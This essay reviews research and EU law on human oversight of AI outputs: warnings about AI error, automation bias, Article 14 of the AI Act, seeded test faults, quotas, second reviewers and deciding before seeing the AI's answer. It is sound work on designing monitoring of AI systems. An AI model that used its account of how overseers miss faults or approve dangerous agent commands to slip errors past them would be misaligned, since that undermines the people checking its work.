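Warnings are cheaper than training and easy to put on a screen. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested them in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants pretended to be doctors and classified pictures of tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. An AI's suggestion appeared above each of the first 60 samples. The suggestion was wrong for ten samples, all of the same kind, with a 60–40 split between the two colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

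In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The other two experiments used a more general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| | AI on, no warning | AI on, warning | AI off later, no warning | AI off later, warning |
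|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment ("20% wrong") | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| Second experiment | 30% | 17% | 28% | 14% |
| Third experiment | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

The warnings seemed to work in the first two experiments. In the first, they did not make people worse at classifying the samples that the AI got right, so people were not simply rejecting its advice. But those samples were easy to classify without help, and in a harder task a warning might make people reject good advice that they needed.

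Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the AI's errors rather than its accuracy, but their evidence for this is weak. People who read that the AI was 80% correct misclassified 20% of the samples it got wrong, compared with 13% for those who read that it was 20% wrong, and the difference was not significant.

The third experiment used the same warning as the second, but the warning hardly reduced errors while the AI was on. People who received the warning but worked without the AI throughout misclassified only 4% of the same samples, compared with 32% for people who had both. So the samples were not hard to classify, and most of the errors in the AI groups came from the AI's advice.

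The researchers still believe that the warning helped once the AI was off, because only the unwarned group then made significantly more errors than people who had never used it. But the warned and unwarned groups, with error rates of 15% and 24%, did not differ significantly from each other. Two similar groups can fall just on either side of the significance threshold when each is compared with a third.

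### What warned people know about themselves

Most participants in these experiments knew that the AI made mistakes and roughly how often. In the third experiment, 85% of those with a warning and 81% of those without one said they had noticed errors. They estimated its error rate at about 20% and 19%, respectively, when it was 16.7%. Yet both groups followed the AI on about a third of the samples it got wrong.

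Participants also had some idea of how much they had relied on the AI. In all three experiments, people who said they had followed its recommendations more had repeated more of its mistakes (correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6). This is better evidence of self-knowledge than most research on reliance provides. But the ratings used a 1-to-9 scale, so they can't show whether people underestimated their reliance overall. Someone could also know that they had usually followed the AI without suspecting that it had led them into errors. Vicente and Matute do not report whether the warning made these ratings more accurate.

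A warning might make people think more highly of their decisions without improving those decisions. Kupfer and colleagues had people choose job applicants using an AI dashboard, and warned some of them that the system could make errors. The people they warned checked more and thought their decisions were better. People who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants, but the researchers do not list better choices among the warning's effects. If the choices stayed the same, the warning made people judge their decisions less accurately, unless they had been underrating them before.

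More precise information doesn't necessarily improve performance either. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people searched sonar images for underwater mines with an automated aid that was right 83% of the time. The aid raised a false alarm on either 12% or 24% of the images without a mine, and this rate changed partway through. Half the participants were told the rate before each block. They trusted the aid more than the others did, and their own readiness to report a mine stayed steadier when the rate changed, but they were no better at telling mines from harmless objects.

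Their confidence in their own ability did not change either. This may not matter much, because both groups' confidence already roughly tracked their performance. Confidence was lowest in the first block of the experiment, when they detected mines worst. Confidence and performance were both higher in a later block without any aid than with the aid that raised more false alarms. People can apparently notice such changes in their own work without a warning, at least when the task is hard enough to make them unsure.

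### Why knowing about a bias may not reveal it

A warning such as "20% of recommendations are wrong" doesn't help an overseer find the wrong ones. If they know nothing else, each recommendation still has an 80% chance of being right, so following it looks sensible every time, but it is sensible only if the overseer would be right less often alone. In the third experiment by Vicente and Matute, people without the AI classified 96% of the critical samples correctly, so participants should have trusted their own judgment over an AI with an overall accuracy of 83%. The warning covered only the AI's accuracy, so to use it well, participants also needed a good estimate of their own.

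People who accept that they are biased must also work out how much to correct for it. A teacher who sees a suggested mark of 5 might be inclined to give 6. She knows that seeing a suggested mark shifts people's own marks towards it. If she would have given 8 without the suggestion, she should add two points, but if she would have given 6 anyway, she should add nothing. Her inclination feels the same in both cases, and she can't now mark the exercise as if she hadn't seen the 5.

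A teacher who believes a warning about automation bias may still doubt that it applies to her. In a study by Pronin and colleagues, most of the students who had rated themselves above average stood by their ratings after reading that people tend to overrate themselves.

Warnings may work better when they describe where the AI goes wrong. In an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, a brief lesson covered how a model can perform differently on different kinds of data. People who took the lesson relied less on the model for data unlike its training data. They could recognise the unfamiliar data instead of having to detect a bias in their own thinking.

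## How should oversight be designed if overseers cannot judge their own vigilance?

An overseer can understand automation bias and still not notice it in a decision they are making. So employers can measure how well overseers check the AI's work, and arrange the work so that one person's lapse does less harm. European law allows such measures, but it also relies on overseers being aware of their own bias.

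### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output automatically or too heavily.

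Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They argue that providers are the wrong party to bear the duty of making overseers aware of it, or at least should not bear it alone. Providers control the design of the system, but the organisations that use it control workloads, targets and working hours, which also affect how well people check. The Act requires those organisations to appoint competent overseers, but not to make them aware of automation bias.

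Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement. An overseer could truthfully tell an inspector that she knows about it, then approve the next faulty output because it looked convincing. Laux and Ruschemeier add that an inspector would struggle to prove that bias had occurred, since many of these decisions have no agreed right answer.

The rule will not apply until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Lawmakers postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of those standards had appeared, on quality management.

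There is little official detail on how to comply. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explain which systems count as high-risk but not how to meet the requirements, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives more practical advice. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. It recommends planted anomalies, workload quotas, breaks and second reviewers, none of which requires overseers to judge their own vigilance. However, the checklist is a self-assessment tool for those institutions and does not interpret Article 14.

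### Green's argument against relying on overseers

A more basic objection is that people can't do what such rules expect of them. Green (2021) argued this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, after surveying 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Some of these documents restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials be able to overrule the machine, and some call for "meaningful" oversight.

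Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the output. When officials can overrule an algorithm, their changes often make decisions worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm can make people trust its wrong recommendations more, even though understanding the algorithm is supposed to be part of meaningful oversight.

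The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI than from a biased one. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, also warns that human intervention can make results worse, because some people accept every suggestion and others reject suggestions on principle.

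Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed algorithms seem safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and those changes raise the worries that the court wanted judges' discretion to settle.

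Green therefore wants government agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then review the justification and decide whether to approve it.

Researchers who are more hopeful about oversight accept that it often fails but think better conditions can improve it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of an interdisciplinary seminar, treats oversight as one of several layers of protection. How well oversight works depends on whether errors are detectable, whether overseers can recognise them, and whether intervening helps. A judge may wait years to learn whether a risk score was right, whereas a programmer can often check code by running it for a minute, so judges' failures are weak evidence about how well programmers oversee AI.

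Sterz and colleagues, whose work the EDPS report builds on, say that for oversight to be effective, overseers need the means to intervene, enough information, the authority to act, and intentions that suit the role. An overseer could meet all four conditions and still stop paying attention without noticing.

Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so his evidence does not show that oversight always fails. He says it is an open question whether better designs would help. He also argues that checking a prediction is harder than making one. This is plausible when the overseer has only the same information as a more accurate machine. It is less plausible for a legal brief, because someone who couldn't write one can still look up whether the cases it cites exist.

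But these replies don't refute his demand for evidence. If oversight works in some conditions and fails in others, an organisation has to test its own overseers rather than rely on their confidence. The Commission's draft guidelines also address part of his worry about rubber-stamping. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk category under these guidelines just by adding a human reviewer.

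### Planting known faults

A seeded error is a known fault that an organisation places among real outputs to test whether overseers catch it. Airports have done this for years with a technique called threat image projection. The software occasionally adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener presses a button if they see a threat. The screener then learns whether they found a planted image or missed one, and the airport records the result.

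The screener never has to estimate their own alertness. The test also happens during ordinary work, so it measures how well they check on a busy afternoon, not only how well they can check in an exam.

An organisation could do the same with AI outputs. It might take a correct summary of a medical record, change the dose of a drug, and put the summary in a reviewer's queue at a random time. If the reviewer approves the altered summary, the software must withdraw it before it can affect the patient's care. Likewise, a fake command planted among those a coding agent proposes must do nothing if the reviewer approves it.

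Experiments on AI oversight have already measured overseers' catch rates by planting faults, such as the silent defects in the coding study and the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. There seems to be no published trial of whether regularly planting faults makes people better at overseeing AI, so the case for using it as an everyday safeguard still rests on its use in airports.

The EDPS also recommends occasionally testing overseers' decisions without the system's support. Combined with seeded errors, these tests would show how much of an overseer's poor performance comes from limited skill and how much from working with the AI. If overseers do much worse with the AI, the employer should look first at how the AI presents its answers. If they do equally badly alone, they probably need better training or an easier way to check.

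### What thirty seeded errors can show

Suppose an overseer catches 18 of 30 seeded errors, a catch rate of 60%. Because 30 is a small sample, her true catch rate could be quite different. A common way to calculate the range of plausible values is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed catch rate, n is the number of seeded errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 30, the interval runs from about 42% to 75%. She might miss more than half of such faults or only a quarter of them.

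More seeded errors narrow the range, but slowly. If a reviewer checks 60 outputs a day and one in 50 contains a seeded error, she will see 1.2 seeded errors a day on average.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 42% to 75% | 25 |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% | 83 |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% | 333 |

Small tests are especially bad for ranking people. If 20 equally good overseers, each with a true catch rate of 60%, get 30 seeded errors each, the luckiest will typically catch about 23 and the unluckiest about 13. A manager could easily mistake this luck for skill, rewarding the first and retraining the second. To reliably tell a 60% overseer from a 70% one, the manager would need about 350 seeded errors for each.

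The same data give a much more precise estimate of the team's catch rate, to within about four percentage points, because those 20 overseers would encounter 600 seeded errors between them. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) studied the airport version and recommended pooling results over time and allowing for the difficulty of each image, since a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is harder to find than a gun on a folded shirt.

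Seeded errors can also help an organisation estimate how many real faults its overseers missed, as software testers have done since the 1970s. If the overseer who caught 60% of the seeded errors also found 12 real faults, there were probably about 20 real faults (12 ÷ 0.6), of which she missed eight. But the total would be about 28 if her true catch rate was 42%, and about 16 if it was 75%.

The weakest part of this method is its assumption that the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Some errors in the coding study were far easier to find than others, so an employer could get almost any catch rate by choosing different errors. It is safer to copy errors the AI has actually made, including some that were discovered only later. Even then, the test leaves out any kind of error that nobody has discovered.

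### Side effects of seeding

People search differently when they expect to find something. In the detection model described earlier, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible catches about 10% of faults when one output in 100 is faulty. If seeding raises that share to three in 100, the same reviewer catches about 23%, because they reject outputs on milder suspicion. They also reject about 0.3% of sound outputs, up from 0.05%.

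So seeding may help people catch real faults, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the seeding continues. If the employer measures a team for a month and then stops, people may go back to their old threshold, and the catch rate may fall without anyone measuring the change.

Short bursts of practice might help keep the benefit. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007), people searched images for rare targets in the laboratory. Brief retraining with many targets and full feedback helped them keep a suitable threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again. A reviewer who reads legal summaries might respond differently.

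Seeding faults also takes time from real work and can annoy reviewers who feel tricked, although telling them in advance should help. A worse problem is that reviewers who find something alarming may assume it is another test and treat it less urgently. The software should therefore reveal a planted fault as soon as a reviewer reports it. If missing a fault leads to punishment, reviewers will have a reason to reject anything doubtful, so the employer must also count the sound outputs they reject.

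Some employers might prefer to monitor attention directly, as carmakers do. Kahn and colleagues report that the driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had been watching a film and ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to install software that has more prominent alerts and suspends automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly fail to stay engaged.

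This measure works even if drivers believe they are paying attention. But a driver can hold the wheel while thinking about something else, and Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the benefit of the changes was still unclear. An office version might pause anyone who approves documents faster than a person could read them, but it would miss people who read every word and believe it too easily.

### Limits on volume and hours

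Employers can limit how many outputs an overseer checks per shift, because people who don't notice their own fatigue, or who underestimate how long a check takes, will not always stop in time. In the earlier example, with a six-hour shift and eight-minute checks, the limit would be 45 outputs, even if the overseer felt able to do more. The eight-minute figure must come from timing real checks that caught faults, since people are bad at estimating how long work with AI takes.

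The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and rotation between tasks so that people don't get too used to any one of them. It also recommends "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions.

These measures are common in other fields. US rules allow a laboratory worker to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides by eye in 24 hours. Under EU rules, airport screeners should normally review a continuous flow of X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes, then spend at least ten minutes away from the images. We can't use either limit to work out how many AI-written reports a person can check, because a report takes longer than a slide and the reader can choose where to slow down.

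No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI overseers different quotas and compared their catch rates. A large employer could find a suitable shift length by planting errors at random times and comparing catch rates early and late in the shift. If 20 overseers each meet an average of 1.2 planted errors during a six-hour day, the team meets about four in the first hour and four in the last. It would take around 90 working days to reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 70% in the first hour to 60% in the last. This is slow, but much better than asking overseers at the end of the day whether they feel tired.

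A quota works only if the employer has a plan for the outputs above it. In the example, 75 of the 120 outputs would have to wait, go to someone else, or go out marked as unchecked. If the software approves them automatically and files them as reviewed, the quota makes the checking look better than it is.

Other targets can also undermine a quota. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated income comparisons to demand repayments from people on welfare. According to the EDPS report, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers rewarded volume. These employees may have known they weren't checking properly, so a different target might have helped more than better self-knowledge.

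### Fewer and better chosen requests

An organisation can let an AI agent do harmless things freely, block some dangerous things outright, and ask a person to approve only the rest. This reduces approval fatigue and makes dangerous actions a larger share of the requests people review.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. In the detection model, a person who reviews them all catches about one of the ten. If an automatic filter sends the person only 50 requests, including nine of the dangerous ones, almost one in five is dangerous. The person then has good reason to be suspicious and catches about five of the nine.

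The model assumes that the person can tell safe requests from dangerous ones equally well in both cases. This is optimistic because the filter removes the obviously harmless requests and leaves the difficult ones. The person also never sees the dangerous requests that the filter wrongly approves, and may check less carefully because the filter exists. An organisation should therefore plant errors before the filter as well as after it.

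Companies already ask people to approve fewer of their AI agents' actions, as Anthropic's automated replacement for permission requests shows. But asking less often is also unlikely to be enough by itself, since most people in Anthropic's test approved the dangerous command even when it came early in a session. The test can't show how much better people would check if they had fewer requests, because it did not randomly vary the number they received.

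When choosing an AI system, how well its uncertainty matches its mistakes can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but only 29.6% of the second's. At eight minutes per review, the first system would need almost 13 more hours of checking for every 1,000 outputs. The second system was probably better at signalling which of its answers needed a check.

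When an agent asks for human approval also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that an agent can store a mistake and reuse it, that one error can cause several more, and that undoing an agent's work may leave its external effects in place. This suggests asking for approval before the agent sends a payment or deletes a database, and checking early decisions that later ones depend on. A request to list the files in a folder needs no human attention.

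Frequent human involvement is still normal. Pan and colleagues, cited in the same paper, studied 86 AI systems in use and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Stopping after ten steps might sometimes work well, but a fixed limit doesn't depend on what the agent is about to do.

### Second checks

If one overseer catches 60% of faults, a second one with the same catch rate should find 60% of the faults that the first missed. Together they would catch 84%:

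1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.84

This sum is right only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and usually they aren't, because some faults are hard for everyone. If half of all faults were like the hardest one in the coding study, which 8% of people resolved, and half were like the easiest, which 75% resolved, one reviewer would catch about 42% of them on average. Two would catch 66% if the sum above held, but they would actually catch about 55%, because the second reviewer would mostly find easy faults that the first overlooked and miss the same hard ones.

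People's mistakes become even more alike if they see the same misleading information. Kahn and colleagues recount how the British Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Many people must have looked at those cases, but another reader who trusts the same accounts adds very little protection. A second reviewer of AI output should therefore work from the original evidence where possible, and decide before seeing the first reviewer's verdict or the AI's.

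Article 14 already requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before an organisation acts on it. But lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and those are probably among the main uses of such systems. The EDPS recommends independent review for any decision with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. It also advises recording how often reviewers disagree and having a procedure to settle disputes.

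Disagreement rates are useful because they don't depend on reviewers' opinions of themselves. If two reviewers work separately and disagree about a fifth of the outputs, at least one of them is wrong about each of those outputs, assuming there is a right answer. But if they agree on everything, they could both be reviewing well or both not paying attention, and the only way to find out is to plant known errors in the outputs and check whether the reviewers catch them.

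Second checks also have drawbacks. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of sound outputs, independently of each other, and either can block an output, together they will block nearly 10% of sound outputs. A second check also doubles the reviewing work, and each reviewer may take less care because the other is there. In the flight simulations described earlier, working in pairs did not reduce automation bias. Those pairs worked together and used older automation, so the experiments are weak evidence about reviewers who work separately.

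Having two people read each case separately is common in medicine, for example in European breast screening. There is less evidence about whether a second reader helps people oversee AI. An AI model could act as a cheap second reader, but it should be a different model from the one that did the work, because two copies of the same model may make the same debatable choice, as the Anthropic trial suggested.

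For most work, an employer can afford a second check of only a sample. The EDPS gives 10% of decisions as an example. A random sample of that size will find at best about a tenth of the missed faults, so it is mainly useful for estimating how many there are. To prevent harm, the employer should also recheck outputs that look risky, such as those a reviewer approved unusually quickly.

### Deciding before the AI does

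People find it hard to say how much an AI's answer has influenced them, so several designs make them think before they see the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach, called cognitive forcing, in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked people to swap ingredients in meals for ones with fewer carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it.

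In the experiment, which had 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing only the AI's suggestion and an explanation. They helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. If an employer lets overseers choose how they work, the overseers may therefore drop the most effective safeguard, and the results of a satisfaction survey would support that choice.

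Results since then have been mixed. In the alien-prescription experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who answered first followed noticeably less of the AI's bad advice when there was a timer on the screen, but only slightly less when there wasn't. Physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing an AI's answer did no better than those who didn't. In the Anthropic trial, analysts who had already taken a side often changed their minds when the agent disagreed, although nobody had asked them to record or defend their view.

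Having people decide before they see the AI's answer has been tested with AI more than most of the other ideas here, and it helps only sometimes. A person's first answer is most useful if they have the skill and time to get it right. If they don't, deciding first may just give them a wrong answer to defend. The design also suits decisions, such as a doctor's diagnosis, better than documents such as a program, which a programmer can't sensibly write in full before reviewing the agent's version.

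Before reading a long output, reviewers could decide what would show that it was wrong. In the club-fee task, for example, they might write down that a charge and an equal refund must come to zero. This would address the main weakness that Dissanayake and colleagues found, which was that many checks could not have revealed the defect. Nobody seems to have tested it as a rule for overseers of AI.

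Asking people to reflect after they have seen the AI's answer can also help, as Ren found with students who used ChatGPT. It is a better fit for work where overseers can't avoid seeing the output first. The main danger is that people get used to the questions and answer them as automatically as they click "approve". A single session can't show whether that happens after six months.

### Self-reports worth keeping

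Overseers still know things that no log records. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully and successfully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they dealt with the fault). An organisation that measures all three can find out which self-reports are informative in its own work. In the coding study, ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence.

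An employer should compare a reviewer's self-ratings only with that reviewer's usual ratings. If she normally rates her thoroughness 4 out of 5 but gives herself a 2 for one output, the employer should have someone else review that output. This use of self-ratings is untested, and it would stop working if reviewers learned that a low rating meant extra work or a talk with their manager.

Feeling sleepy is also worth reporting, since people who feel sleepy often perform worse. An employer can let overseers stop early whenever they want, but should not let them work past the limit just because they say they feel fine.

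People can also report fairly accurately what they skipped. A developer who admits to approving network requests without reading them tells the company exactly where to put a filter. A reviewer who says that an output was too technical for her or that she ran out of time gives similarly useful information. Employers will get honest answers only if they respond by changing the workload or the system instead of blaming the person. The EDPS checklist accordingly includes the question of whether failures lead to reviews of the whole system rather than to scapegoating.
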